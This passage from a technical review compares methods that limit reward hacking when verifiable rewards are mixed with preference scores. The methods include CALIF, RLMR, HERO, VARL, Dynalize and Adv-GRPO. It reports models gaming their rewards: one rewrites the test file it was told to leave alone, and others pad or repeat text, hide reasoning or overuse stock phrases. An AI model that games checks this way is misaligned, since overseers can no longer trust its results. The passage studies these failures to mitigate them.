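The first factor is the probability that the answer meets the constraint, which is what the verifier checks. The second is how natural the answer would be if the user had made the request without the constraint, and IF-RLVR leaves it out. CALIF estimates it with the average log-probability that the reference model gives to each token of the answer when it sees only the request:

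$$\ell(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}).$$

For the small model Qwen3-1.7B, this average was −1.50 before training, or a typical token probability of 22%. Training on constraints alone lowered it to −5.91, or about 0.3%, which means the reference model would almost never have given such answers to the plain request.

Simply rewarding high likelihood led to another hack. The policy wrote long, repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Its typical token probability rose to 51%, its answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and their quality fell below that of the model trained on constraints alone.

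CALIF therefore gives a fixed bonus for likelihoods within a range. Before training, the reference model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them. The likelihood of the constrained answer, $\ell_0$, is the floor, and that of the unconstrained answer, $\ell_1$, is the ceiling. With $v$ as the share of constraints met, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell<\ell_0,\\ v+0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0\le\ell\le\ell_1 \text{ and } v>0,\\ 0 & \text{if } \ell>\ell_1.\end{cases}$$

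Training prompts have at most five constraints, so each is worth at least 0.2 and the bonus can never outweigh a single constraint. In this respect, CALIF protects the constraints better than the threshold rule. The ceiling creates the opposite problem, because an answer that meets every constraint earns nothing if it is too predictable under the reference model.

The table shows the effect of each part on Qwen3-1.7B. Quality is GPT-5.6 Sol's rating, from 1 to 10, of how well each answer fulfilled the request.

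| Training reward | Constraints met on IFBench | Quality | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraints | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Constraints and likelihood, no range | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the floor | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the ceiling | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

Across five models and settings, training on constraints alone raised the average share of constraints met from 27.0% to 44.9% but lowered quality from 4.51 to 2.96. CALIF raised the share to 34.6%, which is 43% of that gain, and quality did not fall (4.59). The difference was clearest on prompts where the original model had broken a constraint and the trained model met it, where quality fell by 2.05 points with constraints alone and by 0.28 with CALIF.

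CALIF also improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons on three other benchmarks, which judge answers against detailed criteria rather than with the training checks. Training on constraints alone improved on them in 14 of the 45. This makes it less likely that CALIF's gains come merely from a subtler way of satisfying its own reward.

A stronger KL penalty was a poor substitute. On Qwen3-1.7B, a penalty strong enough to restore the original quality left only 23.0% of constraints met, up from 22.2% before training. In this experiment, the penalty limited hacking mainly by limiting how much the model learned. It conditions on the whole prompt, so it keeps the policy close to the original model's answers, most of which break the constraints.

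How much time and memory CALIF saves depends on what it replaces. A judge model has to generate its verdicts as text, which is slow, and the stronger of the two judges tested has 30 billion parameters. But a preference model such as Pyatkin and colleagues' processes each answer once and returns a number. CALIF needs a similar extra pass through the reference model, so compared with a preference model it mainly saves memory. The experiments don't include Pyatkin and colleagues' preference model, so they don't show which rule gives better answers.

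They do include judges that award the same bonus of 0.1 to answers above the judge's average score. With the stronger judge, Tülu 3 scored 5.43 for quality and met 26.9% of constraints, compared with 5.23 and 29.8% with CALIF. Qwen3-4B with reasoning showed the same trade-off. The judges used the same instructions in training as the evaluator did in testing, which probably explains part of their lead on quality.

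### A penalty that depends on the group

In creative writing, the preference score measures most of what people want and the constraints only part of it. Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *RLMR*, start from a writing score and subtract a penalty $\delta$ from every text that breaks a constraint. They choose the penalty afresh for each group, just large enough to put all these texts below the group's average, so that their advantage is always negative. For $n$ texts with scores $r_i$, of which $k$ break a constraint, this requires

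$$\delta \ge \frac{n\,r_{\max}+n\gamma-\sum_i r_i}{n-k},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the texts that break a constraint and $\gamma$, usually 0.5, is the smallest allowed distance below the average.

The rule differs most from fixed weights when a well-written text breaks a constraint and most of the other texts also break it. In the made-up group below, the fixed-weight method divides each writing score by 10 and averages it with a constraint score of 0 or 1. The penalty under the new rule is $(4\times9+4\times0.5-23)/1=15$.

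| Writing score | Constraints | Advantage, fixed weights | Score after penalty | Advantage, RLMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | broken | +0.20 | −6 | −0.09 |
| 5 | broken | −0.88 | −10 | −0.79 |
| 5 | broken | −0.88 | −10 | −0.79 |
| 4 | met | +1.55 | 4 | +1.66 |

Fixed weights make the best-written text more likely even though it breaks a constraint, while RLMR makes it slightly less likely. Both methods increase the likelihood of the worst-written text the most, because it is the only one that complies.

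A negative advantage doesn't guarantee that a text ranks below every compliant one. In an example from Liao and colleagues, three texts score 8, 8 and 3, and the second breaks a constraint. With $\gamma=1$, the penalty is 4 and the scores become 8, 4 and 3. The average is 5, so training discourages the second text, but it discourages the third, which is compliant, twice as strongly. Fixed weights would have ranked the second text last. The adaptive penalty therefore controls the direction of each update, but the ranking still depends partly on the writing score.

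When every text in a group breaks a constraint, $n-k$ is zero and no penalty can work. The method discards such groups and draws new prompts, so the policy never learns to prefer the best-written text among several that all break a constraint. It also discards groups in which all the scores are very high or very low.

The writing score comes from a model trained on 200,000 human comparisons. Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, checks the constraints by writing a checklist for each prompt and working through it. It can check requirements that a short program cannot, such as style, but the text it is checking can also mislead it. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-32B. WriteEval is the share of texts that a judge model preferred to a strong reference text, and ComplexBench tests instructions with several constraints.

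| Training | WritingBench (out of 10) | WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 3.9% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Writing score | 7.05 | 8.0% | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Constraint check | 5.73 | 1.2% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Both, fixed weights | 7.13 | 6.4% | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR without discarding groups | 7.34 | 9.3% | 77.8% | 87.1% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.6% | 79.0% | 86.7% |

RLMR beats fixed weights on all four benchmarks. On WritingBench, the penalty accounts for only 0.21 points of the improvement, and discarding groups accounts for the other 0.59. On the two constraint benchmarks, the penalty accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The comparison includes only one fixed weighting, an even split. A weighting that favoured the constraints might have done better on those two benchmarks. Three other models also improved overall under RLMR, although a small DeepSeek model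 scored slightly lower on ComplexBench.

In pairwise comparisons of texts, people preferred RLMR to fixed weights 33.5% of the time and to the writing score alone 45.5% of the time. They could also declare a tie, so RLMR could still be clearly ahead with less than 50%.

### Preference scores inside narrow bands

For mathematics, *Hybrid Reinforcement* proposes Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization (HERO), which has the strictest ordering of these methods. It first sorts the answers to a problem into those that pass the verifier and those that fail. Within each set, it rescales the reward model's scores $r$ to run from 0 to 1 and then squeezes them into a narrow band:

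$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha+2\alpha u & \text{if the answer fails},\\ (1-\beta)+2\beta u & \text{if it passes},\end{cases} \qquad u=\frac{r-\min r}{\max r-\min r}.$$

The minimum and maximum are taken within the set. For problems with answers that are easy to check, both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 0.05. If the reward model gives two correct answers scores of 4 and 9, and two wrong answers scores of 2 and 12, the correct ones receive 0.95 and 1.05, and the wrong ones receive −0.05 and 0.05. The wrong answer that scored 12, the highest of the four, therefore receives far less than either correct answer.

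The researchers call a problem hard to verify if its right answer can take many forms, so that the checker often rejects it. They tested three checkers on 750 answers to such problems. The best accepted no wrong answers but rejected 32% of the right ones, and another rejected 90% of the right ones. A reward model with a low threshold accepted 92% of the right answers but also 46% of the wrong ones. The checkers therefore usually err by rejecting right answers, while the reward model usually errs by accepting wrong ones.

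For the main experiments, they first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base briefly, bringing it to 48.2% on easy-to-verify tests and 47.1% on hard-to-verify ones, and then trained it on 2,000 problems.

| Training problems | Reward | Easy-to-verify tests | Hard-to-verify tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | reward model | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| | verifier | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| | HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |
| Hard to verify | reward model | 55.1% | 53.7% |
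| | verifier | 47.4% | 54.2% |
| | HERO | 56.8% | 56.5% |
| Half of each | reward model | 55.1% | 54.0% |
| | verifier | 56.1% | 58.9% |
| | HERO | 58.8% | 64.1% |

HERO leads in every comparison. Its lead is small when all the training problems are hard to verify, even though the verifier most needs supplementing there. The researchers selected those problems because a generated solution failed the check, so in many groups every answer probably failed and the verifier could not separate good answers from bad. HERO also has the best averages on a weaker model, OctoThinker-8B, leading by 2 to 6 points.

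Adding the two scores with fixed weights did less harm than the paper suggests when it calls the method destabilising. With equal weights, the sum reached 58.7% on the easy-to-verify tests and 61.4% on one of the two hard-to-verify sets, about the same as the verifier alone (58.3% and 61.0%). HERO reached 62.0% and 73.2%. That hard-to-verify set has 250 problems with one answer each, so each score has a standard error of about 3 points, but HERO's lead of about 12 points is too large to be chance alone.

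Most of HERO's advantage comes from grading the failing answers. When the researchers graded only those and gave every passing answer the same reward, the model scored 61.4% on the easy-to-verify tests and 68.4% on the hard-to-verify set. A plausible reason is that some failing answers are correct, and the reward model can score them higher than the wrong ones. It helps less among passing answers because it learned mainly to separate right answers from wrong ones.

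### When the bands stop limiting anything

HERO's bands restrain the reward model less if HERO keeps GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. In any group where all the answers get the same verdict, the reward model alone would set the advantages, and the division would undo the bands' narrowing of its scores, just as it undoes a lower preference weight in a tied group.

HERO's implementation may skip the division by the standard deviation. HERO also multiplies the rewards for each problem by a weight, which is larger when the reward model's scores for that problem vary more. Since the weight is the same for the whole group, dividing by the standard deviation would cancel it. Yet the researchers report that the weight raised accuracy from 60.8% to 62.0% on the easy-to-verify tests and from 69.4% to 73.2% on the hard-to-verify set. Either the implementation departs from the usual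 formula, or the weight had no effect and the gains are due to chance, which is possible for differences of this size.

If the implementation skips the division, the band works as intended and the reward model can shift a passing answer's reward by at most 0.1 before weighting. However, the weighting adds a risk, because an answer that earns an extreme score by exploiting the reward model makes the scores for that problem more varied, which gives the problem more influence on training.

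### More rules instead of a better score

A verifier can also limit rewards unrelated to preference. In *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, Gulhane and Indurthi (2025) trained models that read both images and text. They used rules to score about 16,000 questions with checkable answers and a reward model to score 5,000 open-ended ones. The answers became shorter and often incomplete, whereas preference models usually encourage long-winded answers.

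Gulhane and Indurthi penalise an answer for its length only if it is wrong and shorter than the shortest correct answer in its group. The penalty grows with the difference, up to a maximum. A general reward for length would have encouraged padding, but this penalty doesn't affect correct answers, and a wrong answer gains nothing by growing longer than the shortest correct one. In their training curves, the penalty stopped answers from getting shorter while accuracy continued to improve. They also tried replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 22-million-parameter model that measures how similar an answer is to a reference answer. This score takes little compute and has a fixed target, but it requires a reference answer for every open-ended question.

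Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, used no preference model. Their models answered medical exam questions and had to write their reasoning in a marked section before the answer. Some models put only the answer in that section, and others reasoned outside it. Tarek and Beheshti subtracted a penalty for each fault from the reward for a correct answer. They detected the first fault by using a model that measures similarity of meaning to compare the marked section with phrases such as "the correct answer is", and the second by counting the words before the section.

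The penalties reduced these faults in Qwen2.5-3B from 23% to 5% of answers on questions like those in training, and from 45% to 20% on a different set. In Llama 3.2-3B, the faults fell from 11% to 6% on questions like those in training but rose from 32% to 36% on the different set. Training covered only 1,000 questions once, and each test used 200. The detector that set the penalties was also used to measure hacking, so a model that learned to reveal the answer in words the detector didn't recognize would appear to have stopped doing it. Like DeepSeek's rule against mixed languages, such penalties cover only faults that someone has already described.

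### Where hacking can continue

Only HERO guarantees that an output that fails the check never receives a higher reward than one that passes. All these methods use the second score to rank outputs with the same verdict, but they differ in how much exploiting that score can raise an output's reward.

The idealised model from earlier in the report shows the size of the difference, if we take the rewards as they stand and ignore GRPO's normalisation. Suppose a good answer and an overrated one both pass the check, and the good one starts out 200,000 times as common. HERO's narrow band limits the overrated answer's reward advantage to at most 0.1, which delays this hack but does not prevent it. The overrated answer catches up no earlier than $s=\log(200{,}000)/0.1\approx122$, compared with 24.4 for the gap of 0.5 in the giraffe example.

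A threshold can keep an overrated answer from catching up with a good one, but only if the good answer scores above it. If both answers score above 7 with Pyatkin and colleagues' preference model, they earn the same reward and their proportions never change. But if the good answer scores 6.9 and the overrated one 7.1, their rewards differ by 1.5 and the overrated answer catches up at $s\approx8$. Moskovitz and colleagues also use constraints to stop rewarding a score beyond a limit, but they set the limit by measuring quality, whereas the threshold of 7 is just an average.

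CALIF's range has both a floor and a ceiling. The repetitive text that exploited the plain likelihood bonus lies above the ceiling and receives no reward. However, because the reward depends only on the mean over all tokens, a policy could in principle land inside the range by combining very predictable sentences with strings of keywords. The experiments show no sign of this, but a policy would need this strategy only after easier ways to increase the reward had run out.

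RLMR does not limit the writing score among compliant texts. Discarding groups in which every text scores very highly gives some protection, because once all the texts for a prompt use an overrated style, training on that prompt stops reinforcing it.

All these rules also make the verifier's mistakes matter more. In the group of four texts above, the penalty was 15 on a scale of 10, so wrongly marking one of the best texts as a violation would make it one of the worst. HERO similarly ranks a correct answer that fails the check below every answer that passes. A wrong answer that passes still gets at least 0.95, however low the reward model scores it. Under plain addition, a low preference score could have pulled it below a better answer that the verifier had rejected. The stricter ordering is therefore an advantage only where the verifier is more reliable than the preference model, as it usually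 is in mathematics.

### Whether the runs were long enough

None of these studies trained and measured for long enough to show whether models learn to exploit the second score on outputs that pass the verifier. Pyatkin and colleagues report a single version of their mixed model, saved after 1,100 steps. Yoon and colleagues' models each produced up to three million answers, from four passes over 95,373 prompts with eight answers each. Their models trained on constraints alone hacked the verifier badly over the same number of passes, so CALIF clearly limited that hacking. But they measured quality only at the end of training, so it may have peaked earlier.

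In Liao and colleagues' training curves, training on the writing score alone pushed that score higher than any other method did, but texts grew to over 1,400 tokens and IFEval fell below its starting value. Under RLMR, the writing score also rose, but length stayed under control and IFEval did not fall. These curves rule out the most obvious hack, but they include no independent measure of writing quality, so they could not reveal a drift towards a style that breaks no constraint but is overrated by the model that scores writing.

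HERO is the most informative case because its reward model is known to fail quickly. When the researchers used that model as the only source of reward in training on hard-to-verify problems, the average reward rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH500, a standard test, fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and almost zero by step 150. There was no collapse with easy-to-verify problems.

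HERO's runs went through their 2,000 problems 20 times, about 310 updates, and Qwen3-4B trained without a KL penalty. On hard-to-verify problems, HERO scored 80.0% on MATH500. The same table gives 79.6% for the reward model alone on the same problems, which can only come from before its collapse, so the researchers seem to have chosen a good version of at least that model. HERO's score would be strong evidence of protection if it came from the end of the run, but they don't explain how they chose HERO's version. They acknowledge that the policy may still exploit remaining biases in the reward model. Plotting HERO's accuracy on the hard-to-verify problems well beyond step 150, next to the reward model's score, would show whether the bands prevent the collapse or only delay it.

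## Preference signals that are updated during training

HERO's reward model, which failed quickly when used alone, and the reward models that DeepSeek used for just 400 steps all stayed fixed during training, so the policy could keep learning to exploit the same flaws. Updating the preference signal during training should give the policy less time to exploit any one flaw. Gao and colleagues estimated that retraining the reward model at intervals would make quality peak later in optimization, but they did not test this.

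### Retraining between rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, asked whether such retraining resolves over-optimisation or only postpones it. They ran four rounds, using a gold model instead of people to compare answers. In each round, they trained a new reward model on comparisons of the current policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, then trained the policy on that reward model for 6,000 steps.

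Over-optimisation shrank and the gold score rose from round to round, but for most methods the gains levelled off after three rounds. Every variant still showed a small amount of over-optimisation after the fourth. Reward models trained on the comparisons from all rounds did far better than those trained on only the latest round or on a sample, probably because the older comparisons still covered the older flaws.

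Restarting each round from the original policy was reliable but discarded earlier progress. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Methods that update the reward in the middle of a run may have the same problem, since they never restart the policy.

### A verifier that corrects the reward model

In mathematics, a verifier can be used to correct the reward model during training. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy with a learned reward model that compares each answer with a reference answer, and updated the reward model at every step on pairs of answers. The good answer in each pair came from the policy and had been accepted by a rule-based checker, and the bad one was that answer rewritten by another language model to reach a wrong result.

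Like the checkers tested for HERO, this checker erred mostly by rejecting correct answers. It accepted only 63% of the correct answers, but 96% of the answers it accepted were correct.

Training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a frozen reward model lowered its average accuracy from 54.9% to 38.9%, while updating the reward model during training raised it to 58.0%. Training on the checker alone reached 57.5%, so the learned reward model added only half a point. Because these updates only correct judgments of right and wrong answers, they can't teach a reward model about style.

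### A discriminator in place of a preference model

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, get their corrections from human examples. They replace the preference model with a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell human-written outputs from the policy's. Their method, Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL), multiplies its score by the verifier's:

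$$R(x,y) = v(x,y)\cdot D(\phi(y),x).$$

Here $v$ is 1 if the output passes the check and 0 otherwise, and $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the output. The function $\phi$ selects what the discriminator compares, such as the final code without the reasoning. An output that fails the check receives zero reward, however human it looks, and there is no weight to choose between the two signals.

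The discriminator trains on fresh outputs throughout the run, so the reward for a feature depends on how often the policy produces it. Let $\rho(z)$ be the share of human outputs with feature $z$ and $\pi(z)$ its share among the policy's passing outputs. A perfect discriminator then gives

$$D^{*}(z) = \frac{\rho(z)}{\rho(z)+\pi(z)}.$$

A feature that is twice as common in the policy's outputs as in people's earns 1/3, and one that is half as common earns 2/3.

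The formula for when a bad output overtakes a good one assumed that the bad output's lead in reward stays constant during training. Here the lead shrinks as the bad output spreads. If stock templates made up 1% of the reference pictures, a template's reward would fall to about 0.01 once the policy produced almost nothing else.

Averaged over the policy's outputs, the reward is

$$\alpha\left(\frac12-\frac{\Delta}{4}\right), \qquad \Delta=\sum_z\frac{(\rho(z)-\pi(z))^2}{\rho(z)+\pi(z)},$$

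where $\alpha$ is the pass rate. The divergence $\Delta$ is 0 when the two distributions match and 2 when they have nothing in common. The policy therefore does best by always passing the check and reproducing the whole range of human outputs. A fixed score doesn't reward variety in this way.

Damani and colleagues considered other functions of $D$, such as the log-odds, $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$. The log-odds would be negative for any output that looks more like the model's than a person's, so passing the check with such an output would earn a lower reward than failing it. The probability $D$ itself avoids this because it stays between 0 and 1.

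### Bug fixes and stories

The bug-fixing experiment used 22,000 faulty programs from programming contests, each with unit tests and a human-written fix. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was instructed not to rewrite everything from scratch, but it did so when trained on the unit tests alone. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as training on the tests alone did, while keeping edits close in size to the human ones.

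In one example, a program lost its sorted list by misusing Python's sort function and incorrectly used "^" for exponentiation. VARL's model fixed both errors and left the rest of the program unchanged. A model trained only to imitate human fixes corrected one error, and the model trained only on tests wrote a new program that was also wrong.

For stories, the "verifier" was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which compared each story with a human one for the same prompt. The experiment therefore shows how a discriminator affects training on a preference reward. When the model was trained on the judge alone, more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. VARL raised the share of stories that beat the human one from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge alone raised it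 slightly more, but VARL's stories were more varied and closer in style to human writing.

A different model, GPT-5.5, judged the final stories, so the win rate is a reasonable held-out measure. The style measurements are less independent because training targeted some of the qualities they cover. The discriminator read short descriptions of each story that included its tone and descriptive richness, and both are among the 15 features GPT-5.5 used to measure style.

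### A verifier that the policy can rewrite

The third experiment comes closest to showing whether hacking is prevented or delayed. In Countdown-Code, the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target, and it returns both its solution and the file that tests it. The model is instructed not to change the test file, but training runs whatever version it returns, so it can pass by rewriting the test. Damani and colleagues measured true accuracy with the original file.

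When trained on the check alone, the model quickly learned to rewrite the tests. The hacking rate stayed above 96% even with a KL penalty of 0.001 or 0.01. Damani and colleagues explain that the penalty applies to each token, while hacking is a property of the whole answer. There is a simpler reason in the idealised model. If a hack initially appears in one answer in a thousand, producing it every time adds $\log 1000\approx6.9$ to the divergence. At a penalty of 0.01, that subtracts about 0.07 from the objective, while the hack adds 1.

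VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, nearly matching the accuracy from training on the original test file, and its hacking rate was 1%. Hacking began to spread around step 30, then fell to almost zero. Damani and colleagues suspect that once the hack had become common, the discriminator learned to recognise it as typical of the model.

Their explanation fits the formula for $D^{*}$, but the formula does not predict so low a final rate. The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini rather than people, and 10% of them also contained the hack. A perfect discriminator would give these rewards for passing answers:

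| Hacks among the policy's passing answers | Reward for a hack | Reward for an honest solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 |

A perfect discriminator would reward a hack more than an honest solution as long as hacks were rarer in the policy's answers than in the demonstrations, so it would tend to bring hacking back to at least 10%. This didn't happen in the experiment, possibly because half of the discriminator's training examples from the policy were a random sample of all earlier passing outputs. It therefore continued to classify the hacks from step 30 as the policy's output after the policy had stopped producing them. This explanation is an inference, and the researchers did not test VARL without the earlier outputs.

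Multiplying the rewards also mattered. Suppose the discriminator gives hacks 0.05 and honest attempts 0.6, and the policy solves 20% of problems honestly. Adding the rewards gives a hack 1.05 and an honest attempt 0.8 on average, while multiplying them gives 0.05 and 0.12. In the experiments, adding the rewards did clearly worse than multiplying them on Countdown-Code but about as well on bug fixing, where the discriminator and the tests rarely conflict.

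### Reference pictures for image generators

*The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to Stable Diffusion 3. Its method, Adv-GRPO, uses a stronger generator, Qwen-Image, to make eight reference pictures for each prompt. Adv-GRPO then trains the policy with PickScore as the reward until the policy's pictures score higher on average than the references. Mao and colleagues take this as a sign of reward hacking and train the last two layers of PickScore's image model to rank the references higher again.

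For text in pictures, they do something different. The OCR check is a fixed program, so they combine it with a second fixed score:

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{OCR}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{sim}_{\text{CLIP}},$$

where $\mathrm{sim}_{\text{CLIP}}$ measures how similar the picture is to a reference picture. This is ordinary per-sample mixing with nothing updated, so its success can't count as evidence for updating the reward.

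Both runs matched Flow-GRPO on the training reward. PickScore rose from 21.70 to 22.78, compared with 22.82 for Flow-GRPO, and text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.91 under both methods. People then compared pairs of pictures for quality, aesthetics and how well they followed the prompt.

| Reward | Compared with | Measure | Share preferring Adv-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore, updated | Flow-GRPO | quality | 70.0% |
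| PickScore, updated | original generator | aesthetics | 72.6% |
| OCR and CLIP similarity | Flow-GRPO | aesthetics | 85.3% |
| OCR and CLIP similarity | original generator | agreement with prompt | 77.6% |

At an equal score, people clearly preferred the pictures from both mixtures. But compared with the original generator, the PickScore run still lost image quality and the OCR run still lost a little aesthetic appeal. After 1,000 iterations, updating PickScore had reduced hacking but not eliminated it.

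The size of the advantage is uncertain because the paper describes the votes in two ways. The main text reports 12,000 judgements by 12 experts, but the appendix describes 100 questions with three votes each. If those 300 votes were split evenly across all ten comparisons in the study, a win rate of 70% would be based on 30 votes and have a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

Mao and colleagues also report that a KL penalty did worse than their method, Adv-GRPO, scoring 21.84 on PickScore and 0.80 on text. In Liu and colleagues' own experiments, a related generator with a KL penalty scored much higher on both, so Mao and colleagues' baseline was probably penalised too strongly or trained too briefly to be a fair test. The comparison with a mixture of PickScore and OCR is also flawed, because the mixture trained one model on both rewards, while Adv-GRPO's two scores come from separate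 models.

In another version, Mao and colleagues replace PickScore with a small classifier that uses features from DINO, a general-purpose vision model, to tell reference pictures from generated ones. People preferred the resulting pictures to the original generator's on all three measures, with a preference rate of 72.4% for aesthetics. The score on GenEval, which was not a training reward, rose from 0.61 to 0.69. This is far below what training directly on GenEval achieves, but no measure of quality fell. The paper does not test the classifier combined with an object check, which would be the closest image counterpart to VARL.

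### Penalties written during training

Dynalize, a method from researchers mainly at the health company Sword Health, leaves the preference model as it is and subtracts penalties for its mistakes. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, have a large language model read a sample of the policy's responses every five steps, together with their scores. It looks for bad habits that the preference model seems to reward and describes each one as a rule. A smaller model, the judge, then checks every response against the current rules. The reward is

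$$R = r_{\text{pref}}(x,y) - 0.5\,\sum_j h_j(x,y),$$

where $h_j$ is 1 if the response breaks rule $j$. A rule disappears once no sampled response breaks it. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a deduction of 0.5 turns an even contest into one that the response would win only 38% of the time.

The experiments used no verifier, so the results apply only to the preference half of a mixture of verifiable and preference rewards. The policy, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, was trained for 200 steps on each of two tasks. In the counselling task, it wrote a counsellor's next reply to a patient, and the preference model was trained on psychologists' judgements. In the creative writing task, it wrote short stories. Two outside benchmarks, MindEval (scored from 1 to 6) and EQ-Bench (0 to 100), measured quality during training.

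| Task | Reward | Best benchmark score | Score at step 200 | Preference score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | preference model | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| | with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Creative writing | preference model | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| | with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the preference score kept rising while the benchmark scores peaked and then fell. The penalties raised the peak and reduced the later fall to just under 40% of its size without them on both tasks. Some of the remaining decline may not be real, because the peak is the highest of several noisy scores, which exaggerates any fall from it.

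GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and also judged both benchmarks. To check for bias, Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the counselling conversations again. Both models' ratings showed the same pattern, with a slightly smaller fall under Dynalize, from 4.13 to 4.06 in each case.

The hacks were easy to recognise. Without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies ended up starting with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The habits also spread to the reasoning, which the preference model did not score. In creative writing, the share of reasoning texts that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

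Dynalize can act only after a habit has spread. Until a rule covered replies beginning with "Okay", they became as common as they did without penalties. Each reading covers 32 responses, two from each of 16 prompts, and the method keeps a rule only if responses to at least two prompts support it. A habit that occurs independently in 5% of responses would meet this condition in 47% of readings, and one that occurs in 1% of responses would meet it in only 4%.

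Baldo and colleagues note that starting a reply with "Okay" is harmless unless most replies start that way. Their judge applies the same penalty whether 1% or 60% of replies do so, whereas VARL's discriminator would lower the reward only if the opening were overused.

### A retrained preference model, hacked again

Baldo and colleagues then tested whether they could use their findings to repair the preference model. They made about 15,000 pairs from the training responses, each matching a high-scoring reply that broke no rule with a reply to the same prompt that broke at least one. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 examples, trained a new preference model and started again.

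The benchmark score rose and fell as before, while the new model's score kept rising. Dynalize found mostly different habits when run with this model. The new and old models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data (78.6% and 78.5%), so the test did not indicate how either would behave in training.

In terms of the four-output model, retraining lowered the score of one stock template and another replaced it. But this was a single repair between two runs. Wolf and colleagues' four rounds suggest that repeated repairs reduce the damage, though with diminishing returns. A longer conversation did not remove the problem either. When the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, the preference model's input included the repeated phrases, but training on its score alone still led to a rise and fall.

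### What else can fail

Updating the reward during training changes what the policy is optimised for, but the policy can still exploit it. VARL's discriminator sees only the output of $\phi$. When it was given full stories instead of descriptions, it relied mostly on their length, and the policy alternated between long and short stories. In the main story experiment, the same Gemini model wrote the descriptions and judged the stories, so a text that misled it could raise both scores. Dynalize used the same judge to penalise habits and to measure how many remained, a weakness it shares with Tarek and Beheshti's experiment. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other until they settle on a new form of hacking that is harder to detect.

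Updating a preference signal also requires information from outside the training run, because Moya and colleagues' proof that the training record alone can't reveal hacking applies here. Hong and colleagues add a rule-based checker, Damani and colleagues add demonstrations, Mao and colleagues add images from another generator, and Baldo and colleagues add a stronger model's judgments of writing quality. Each method can correct only the flaws that its outside source reveals. An ensemble of preference models trained on the same data adds no outside information.

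When the preference signal is learned from demonstrations or reference pictures, those examples also limit what the policy can usefully learn. By the formula for $D^{*}$, a feature that never occurs in the demonstrations earns no reward, even if people would love it. VARL reduces this problem by leaving correctness to the verifier, so the policy can become more accurate than the demonstrators but can't improve on their style. Adv-GRPO is based on the assumption that a picture scoring above the references is a result of reward hacking. Its style experiments show how strongly the references affect the output, since a generator trained with anime pictures as references learned to draw anime.

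Training two models against each other is also less stable. Damani and colleagues trained the discriminator for 20 steps before the policy began to learn, kept a store of old outputs, and stopped updating the discriminator whenever its accuracy exceeded 80%. They say these measures reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

These methods add different amounts of computation to training. VARL trains a second model as large as the policy. Dynalize's judge, which is about the same size as its policy, must process all 512 responses at every step, though the larger model that writes the rules runs in the background. Adv-GRPO needs less computation during training because it updates only a few layers or a small classifier, but someone must supply the reference images.

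### The length of the runs

The runs were short. The table lists one pass over the data for VARL, with eight answers per prompt and 128 prompts per step.

| Experiment | Length | Outputs scored | Quality over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, bug fixing | about 172 steps | 176,000 | not reported |
| Damani and colleagues, stories | about 195 steps | 200,000 | not reported |
| Damani and colleagues, Countdown-Code | about 117 steps | 120,000 | hacking rose, then fell to almost zero |
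| Mao and colleagues | 1,000 iterations | – | not reported |
| Baldo and colleagues, each task | 200 steps | 102,400 | small decline after the peak |

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, by comparison, produced about 5.3 million answers. For bug fixing, stories and pictures, a decline could have begun before training ended, or soon after, without showing up in the results. Countdown-Code is the only case in which a hack appeared and then receded, and the hack stayed rare for the remaining 90 steps or so. It was also easy to spot, because an altered test file looks very different from an unaltered one.

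In the counselling run, Dynalize was still adding rules when training stopped. It added six of its 20 rules after step 150, the last at step 187. Some of these six describe nearly the same fault as earlier rules, such as explaining too much psychology before suggesting an exercise, so they may not all be new hacks. Even so, a longer run would probably have needed more rules.
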